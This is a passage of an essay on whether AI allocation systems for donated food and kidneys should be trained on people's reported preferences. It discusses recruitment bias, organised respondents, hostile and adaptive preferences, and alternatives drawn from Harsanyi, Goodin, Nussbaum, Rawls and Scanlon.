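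Recruitment can exclude eligible people. When people answered the food service's email, the researchers replied in the order the messages arrived, while also trying to include a variety of people. All but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who gave details of their education had at least a bachelor's degree. Food Rescue Hero observes that busy dispatchers tend to favour charities with someone free to answer the phone. Recruiting people by how quickly they reply to an email has a similar bias, so the same charities may miss out on both food and a vote. Lee and colleagues planned to recruit minority participants directly and to teach clients about the service before asking for their views.

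Children need someone to speak for them. In the kidney exercise, being under 18 was one of the criteria, and one adult wrote that a child "can wait at this time". Adults who vote on children's priority know that they will never receive it themselves, although some are parents. The OPTN presented the exercise to its paediatric committee, whose members can argue for children's interests. A proxy should argue for those interests rather than guess at preferences, since nobody can know how a two-year-old would weigh urgency against waiting time.

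A random sample of the public would include some future patients, because most people who will need a kidney in ten years are healthy now. A survey of current patients and professionals would miss most of them. Because people's risks differ, the sample could include more people from groups with high rates of kidney disease. The designer should also repeat the consultation from time to time, so that later claimants can influence the weights that apply to them.

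### Organised and malicious respondents

An open consultation also attracts campaigns. At least two of the comments in HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* contain the same paragraph, which repeats objections from an earlier letter by the Lung Transplant Foundation and other patient organisations. Nothing suggests that the commenters were insincere, and a patient who is short of breath may reasonably borrow an advocate's words. But the number of such comments depends on both how many people agree with a group and how well it organises. Officials should therefore treat the comments as a source of arguments, and use a random sample if they want to know how common a view is.

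Group weights can limit a campaign or make it more powerful. If 50 more volunteers had joined the food project, the volunteers as a group would still have had 19 per cent of the weight. The other groups would have kept their influence, but the original six volunteers would have lost most of theirs. Small groups are the easiest to capture. In the kidney exercise, respondents stated their own connection to transplantation when they signed up, so six friends could all have registered as members of the public and outnumbered the four or so already there. With equal weight for each group, the six would have controlled about 10 per cent of the result, compared with 1.4 per cent if each respondent had counted equally.

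Lee and colleagues doubt that participants in their project could gain by answering falsely, because each model votes on many donations that nobody can foresee. This reasoning holds for someone who wants a particular carload of bread, but it is less convincing for the manager of a small pantry, who could favour small pantries in every answer and expect to benefit over time. One such manager would have only 3 per cent of the vote, but several could act together.

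They also mention that some participants may hold socially unacceptable views, and suggest limiting the algorithm to principles that everyone could accept. A designer can do part of this by withholding features such as race, as they did. Checking the quality of people's answers is harder. They consider using a model's accuracy as a test, since accuracy was low when people said they were applying their rules inconsistently. But the volunteer who was worried about poverty put a lot of effort into her model, and the version trained on her pairwise answers still predicted only 68 per cent of her later choices. The rule she wrote herself predicted 88 per cent. If she had relied on the trained model, a filter that rejected models below 70 per cent would have removed her views from the vote.

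## Should reported preferences decide an allocation at all?

Even if a developer consulted everyone with a stake in a decision, weighted their answers sensibly and discarded the careless ones, the system might still learn to allocate unjustly. Harsanyi observed in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977) that most people raised in a slave-holding society claimed to see clearly that its practices were right. An allocation system trained on an accurate survey of their views would have favoured slave owners.

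Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, concludes that AI "cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices". People can be mistaken about what is right, however many of them agree. But a designer who overrides people's reported preferences needs a way to tell which ones are wrong, and may be mistaken too.

### Hostile preferences

As Goodin (2010) points out in *Laundering preferences*, a rule that only adds up satisfaction cannot distinguish the benefit of feeding a starving person from the benefit of indulging that person's sadism. Even mild hostility can decide an allocation if enough people share it. Suppose a carload of bread would give each of five refugee families 0.3 units of satisfaction, and seeing them go without would give each of their 95 neighbours 0.02. The neighbours' total is 1.9 and the families' is 1.5, so a system that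 maximises total satisfaction withholds the bread.

Harsanyi defended adding up people's preferences, but excluded those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that a utilitarian satisfies other people's preferences out of general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help them hurt another out of malice. He still considered a hostile person part of the moral community, "but not with his whole personality".

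Some utilitarians saw no need for this. In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, Hare set aside very unusual cases, arguing that sound everyday principles are meant for situations people actually meet. But the neighbours can be prejudiced without being fanatics, and when scores break ties between patients, even a faint prejudice decides every tie.

Deciding which preferences to exclude is harder. Harsanyi's list includes envy and resentment, so a designer who applied it strictly might discard the complaint of a pantry that gets half as much food as its neighbour. Harsanyi admitted that there was not yet a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin was suspicious of a much larger class, *external preferences*, which concern what other people should get. Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, gives a reason to leave out pure concern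 for others, which is that including it counts some people's welfare several times. If ten friends want a popular client to have the bread, a system that adds up everyone's preferences counts that client's benefit once for the client and again for each friend, while it counts the benefit to a client without friends only once.

However, a learned allocation system that ignored all external preferences would have almost nothing to learn from. The people who chose between kidney patients in surveys had nothing to gain from their answers, and a fairness judgement always concerns other people's shares. Ng's objection applies when a system treats an answer as a wish whose satisfaction benefits somebody, but not when it treats the answer as an opinion about what is right. Such an opinion may be good or bad, but nobody is owed an allocation that follows it.

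Goodin looks for ways to discard preferences on grounds that the people who hold them would accept. A dispatcher might notice that she favours pantries run by people she likes, and wish that she didn't. A system that ignored this habit would respect her own view of her preferences. People might also agree to give up their meddlesome preferences if everyone else does the same. These arguments work less well against a bigot who is content with his preferences, and Goodin concedes that designers may eventually have to rely on ideals that do not come from preferences.

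Pairwise answers rarely reveal a respondent's motive. One respondent may put heavy drinkers last out of contempt, and another because they believe people should be held responsible for their habits. A designer who removes drinking from the questions excludes both motives.

### Preferences shaped by deprivation

People who have long been deprived may ask for little. Gabriel quotes Sen's remark that someone who has had a life of misfortune "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than a luckier person. A system that gives people what they ask for can therefore preserve an old injustice indefinitely.

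Suppose two pantries serve equal numbers of equally poor clients, but last month one got eight boxes of bread and the other got four. Each manager asks for 50% more than the pantry is used to, so they request 12 and six. If the service has 12 boxes each month and divides them in proportion to the requests, the pantries will keep getting eight and four, even though both managers are sincere and the service treats their requests alike.

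*Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, which concerns young people who rejected higher education, distinguishes two versions of the problem. In Jon Elster's version, people talk themselves out of wanting what they cannot have, like the fox who decides the grapes are sour. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worried more about self-abnegation, in which people give up their own claims. This could also distort fairness judgements, because a poor client may sincerely say that others should come first.

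Nussbaum argues in *Women and Human Development* that political principles should not rest on preferences, because "habit, fear, low expectations, and unjust background conditions" deform them. She would start from what people need to function well. She describes a government programme that challenged women's acceptance of their circumstances. The women immediately answered "We are cleaner now" when someone asked them what had changed most.

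A critic can object that this approach gives outsiders too much licence. Khader, in *Adaptive preferences*, warns that defining adaptive preferences as a lack of autonomy makes us especially likely to discount deprived people's perspectives. A designer who assumed poverty had distorted clients' wishes would have one more reason to leave them out, as the food service did.

It seems safer to use facts to decide how much food a pantry needs, and clients' wishes to decide what kind. Gabriel notes that most people accept some core elements of well-being, and common lists include nutrition and health. A designer can also tell the managers what other pantries receive and then ask again. If the neglected pantry's request rises from six boxes to twelve, the first answer was a poor guide to its needs.

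### Answers people would take back

Harsanyi distinguished *manifest* preferences, which people show in their behaviour, from *true* preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind. Suppose a respondent ranks a heavy drinker last for a kidney only because they think it would soon fail in that patient. If it would last as long as in anyone else, the respondent's true preference is presumably to treat the patients alike.

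This is a good reason to give respondents the facts before asking them, but a weaker reason to let a system guess what they would say. Gabriel cites Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal, including a cruel one. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that more reflection always improves people's ethics, citing a philosopher whose reasoning led him to conclude that humanity should stop having children. The designer would also have to decide whether to imagine people reflecting alone or in a group, and when the reflection stops.

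### When the best option is missing

Even a well-informed, kindly person can choose only from the available options. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) examines this limit in San Francisco's public schools. In 2011 the school district introduced an algorithm that assigned children to schools using their families' ranked lists. Parents could rank as many of the 72 elementary schools as they liked. The algorithm satisfied their preferences as efficiently as it could, using priority categories and a lottery to allocate places at popular schools.

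The district wanted diverse classrooms and equal access to good schools. Segregation got worse instead, and in 2018 the district voted to redesign the system. A better matching algorithm would not have solved the problem, because schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice.

Robertson and Salehi interviewed parents to find out why. Working out a list took many hours of school tours and online research. White, well-off parents said their peers strongly preferred a few schools they regarded as the best, often those with more white, well-off pupils. Other parents had no car and could not consider distant schools because the district ran too few school buses. The district gave priority to children from neighbourhoods with the lowest-performing schools, and most of those eligible got their first choice, but many still went to under-served schools.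 An advisory council of African American parents wanted the district to build strong programmes in poor neighbourhoods so that children would not have to leave, a wish that parents could not express by ranking the existing schools.

Robertson and Salehi conclude that satisfying preferences efficiently can hold back distributive justice, because the lists reflect the inequalities the district was trying to reduce. Their evidence shows that the lists were a poor guide to what families needed, but not that another system would have done better. A family that turned down a good school because there was no bus might still have wanted a choice of schools if there had been one. Parents were also ranking schools for their own children, whereas the food service asked people to judge between charities. Robertson and Salehi think that collecting preferences can work well when participants have fairly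 equal power and resources.

The food service's questions had the same limitation, though. Participants compared charities that were already partners, so they couldn't say that the service should find a partner in a district without one. Likewise, people choosing between two kidney patients can't say that hospitals should do more to recruit donors. A designer could let respondents reject both options and explain why, but this would help only if someone with the power to add options read the replies.

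### Decisions that come before the vote

Baum mainly argues that designers cannot avoid ethical decisions by following society's views. They must first settle *standing* (whose views count), *measurement* (how to find out what those views are) and *aggregation* (how to combine them). Consulting people can't settle these questions for designers, just as a vote can't settle who gets to vote in it; in the United States, for example, women could gain the vote only if men voted for it.

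Any of these decisions can reverse a result. In the earlier bread example, changing the groups' weights sent the food to a different pantry. Baum illustrates measurement with a review of 41 studies of how much less people value future gains and losses than present ones. The discount rates ranged from −6 per cent, which means the future matters more than the present, to infinity, which means the future doesn't matter at all. Much of the variation seems to come from how the researchers measured the rate. A kidney system that learned such a rate would use it to decide how much the later years of a transplant are worth.

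A designer also cannot simply appeal to the wisdom of crowds, because the claim that crowds choose better requires a standard of what is better, and getting that standard from the crowd would be circular. Baum grants that people may be entitled to a say in decisions that affect them, but thinks consulting them can at most reduce how far designers impose their own views.

Asking people can substantially reduce how much designers decide themselves. The food service's researchers had to choose the participants and the voting rule, but they did not decide how to weigh poverty against distance. They could also publish their choices and revise them later. Baum's argument undermines a developer's claim to be neutral, but it does not undermine the practice of asking people. He accepts that a designer who picks an ethical theory instead must justify that choice too.

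*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a later paper by Baum, adds that people can try to manipulate the values such a system follows. Because education and public debate also change people's values, a designer needs ethical standards to tell good influences from bad ones.

### Rights as limits

One alternative is to let preferences decide only within limits, such as a ban on racial discrimination. Goodin distinguishes *input filters*, which keep some preferences out of the calculation, from *output filters*, which rule out some results. Rights usually work as output filters. The food service used an input filter when it hid addresses from its participants.

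An input filter may not be enough. Suppose people agree that, in a tie, a kidney should go to the patient without a certain other health problem, and that the exchange tosses a coin if both patients or neither have it. In one ethnic group, 80 per cent of patients have the problem, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else. If a random patient from that group is tied with a random patient from outside it, the rule gives the kidney to the patient from the group 8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.4) and to the other patient 48 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.6). A coin toss decides the remaining 44 per cent. Even though the system has no data on ethnicity, the patient from the group gets the kidney only 30 per cent of the time overall.

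Only a check on results would reveal this gap. Someone would then have to decide whether the health problem justifies it, which is a question about what counts as discrimination.

Goodin thinks output filters are not enough either, because counting a degrading preference is itself disrespectful. If the food service counted the neighbours' hostility before overruling it, the refugee families would get their bread but still have reason to feel insulted.

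### Principles that everyone could accept

Limits give little guidance for choosing among the allocations they permit. The philosophers John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon looked for principles that people could accept despite their different values. Rawls hoped for an *overlapping consensus*, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. For example, a Christian might support a guaranteed minimum of food out of charity, and a socialist out of solidarity. Scanlon asked whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, given how it and the alternatives would affect each person.

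*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) describes Gabriel's proposal to extend Rawls's idea to AI through a "global overlapping consensus". Gabriel sees an advantage in aligning AI with moral beliefs or principles, because these can leave people free to choose within fixed constraints. Such beliefs or principles can also take account of how well off each person is compared with others, what choices people have made and whether an action violates someone's rights.

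A food service could start by guaranteeing every charity at least one delivery a month. With 60 charities and 300 donations a month, this would use 60 donations and leave 240 for the learned ranking. A remote pantry could reasonably reject a rule that never served it, but a nearby pantry would find it hard to object to a van occasionally going elsewhere.

Scanlon's test can also reach a different answer from a vote. In the earlier choice between bringing food to a district that had none and slightly shortening the queues elsewhere, the plan to shorten queues narrowly won the pairwise comparisons. Scanlon would compare one person's objection with another's, regardless of how many people are in each queue, and a person who goes without food has a much stronger objection than one who waits a little longer.

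The test is less decisive for kidneys because whichever patient loses has a serious objection. Both patients might reasonably accept a fair procedure but disagree about whether it may consider past drinking. The result then depends mostly on what "reasonably" means, and someone has to interpret it.

### Norms for the job

Moral principles can be too general to settle how to run a van service. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems follow norms suited to their social role, which the stakeholders should negotiate. The system would then treat people's answers as evidence of what the norms require, rather than as preferences to satisfy for their own sake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that chatbot training already works somewhat like this, since evaluators usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they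 personally want it.

In the food service, the question would change from "Which charity should get this?" to "What would a good dispatcher do?" A good dispatcher doesn't send frozen meat to a pantry without a freezer, favour friends or forget the charities that never call. People who disagree about how much poverty and distance should count may well agree on this. In kidney allocation, the norms might forbid anyone to depart from the order of the waiting list without recording a medical reason.

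Zhi-Xuan and colleagues anticipate that stakeholders may not reach agreement. They suggest that a system could follow the norms that people *would* agree on, but this relies on someone's guess about an agreement that nobody has made. They expect agreement on norms to be much easier than agreement on a single scale for ranking every outcome. That is plausible, but an allocation system still has to rank the candidates in a close case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that each party could run its own system where this does little harm to others. Two food charities with separate donors could follow different policies, although their clients might still be treated unequally. Separate systems would not help with kidneys, because a kidney given to a patient in one system is no longer available to patients in the other.

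### Talking before voting

A designer could bring people together instead of guessing what they would agree on. Goodin thinks people launder their preferences in public, because "it would be good for me" is a weak argument in front of others. He cites anthropologists who observed village meetings in Thailand. Villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, and the community's interests became more important as the discussion went on.

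People may change their priorities even without a meeting. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a developer who worked on a resource allocation system recalls that many participants ended with very different priorities than they started with. Someone might begin by thinking only about resources close to home, then wonder during the pairwise comparisons whether poverty should matter too.

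If the food service held a discussion before a vote, volunteers could hear from clients why a missed delivery matters, and clients could hear why volunteers quit. Everyone would then answer the comparisons privately. If discussion replaced the vote, it would have to continue until people agreed, which favours those with the most time and confidence and anyone who likes the current arrangement. Baum warns that groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members. Robertson and Salehi add that marginalised people need affordable ways to take part, which may mean help with transport and childcare.

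The Thai meetings show that discussion can change votes, but they don't show that it makes the votes fairer. A pantry manager may also learn from such discussion to describe self-interest as principle.

### The case for asking people anyway

These objections to using preferences would be stronger if we could rely on someone else to know the right answer. But experts and committees also disagree, as the US kidney consultation and the change to the lung policy both showed. Harsanyi's remark about slave-holding societies applies to experts too, since they grow up in the same society as everyone else.

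Experts' priorities can also be hard to see. 412 Food Rescue's dispatchers had no written weights, and only an analysis of their records showed how unevenly they were distributing the food. A preference vector at least gives the weight of distance relative to poverty as a number, which a pantry manager can read and dispute.

Harsanyi defended preferences on the ground that a person's wants are the ultimate test of what is good for *that person*. This is a strong reason to let a pantry choose bread over beans, but it gives online workers no authority over who gets a kidney. The better argument for consulting those workers is that people who must live under a rule have a claim to help shape it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* argues that the legitimacy of principles for AI depends on people's right to influence them, and that nobody has a monopoly on the truth. A patient denied a kidney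 under a rule the public helped to write has been treated differently from one denied it because of an engineer's private opinion, even if the rules are identical.

### Disagreements that remain

Some disagreements would largely disappear under the alternatives to relying on reported preferences. Facts and discussion can correct a false belief about how long a kidney will last. A ban on discrimination can remove the influence of racism without needing a majority to outvote racists. A guaranteed minimum can protect remote pantries, and norms for dispatchers can deal with favouritism.

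Disagreements about how to weigh legitimate considerations are harder to resolve. In the kidney interviews, most participants kept their opinions after explaining them at length, although to a researcher and not to people who disagreed. A designer who replaces people's votes with moral principles may just have to combine the principles instead. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik distinguish social aggregation, which combines different people's views, from moral aggregation, which combines different values. If a committee agrees that need, waiting time and expected benefit all matter, it still has to decide how much each one counts, and its members may be as divided as the public.

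In the earlier tie for a kidney, Ruth drinks heavily and Sam has had skin cancer. Neither has more right to the kidney than the other. Each could reasonably object to losing, and two conscientious doctors might choose differently after hearing the same arguments. The doctors could agree to toss a coin, but they would still be taking a side, because people disagree about whether Ruth's drinking should count against her.
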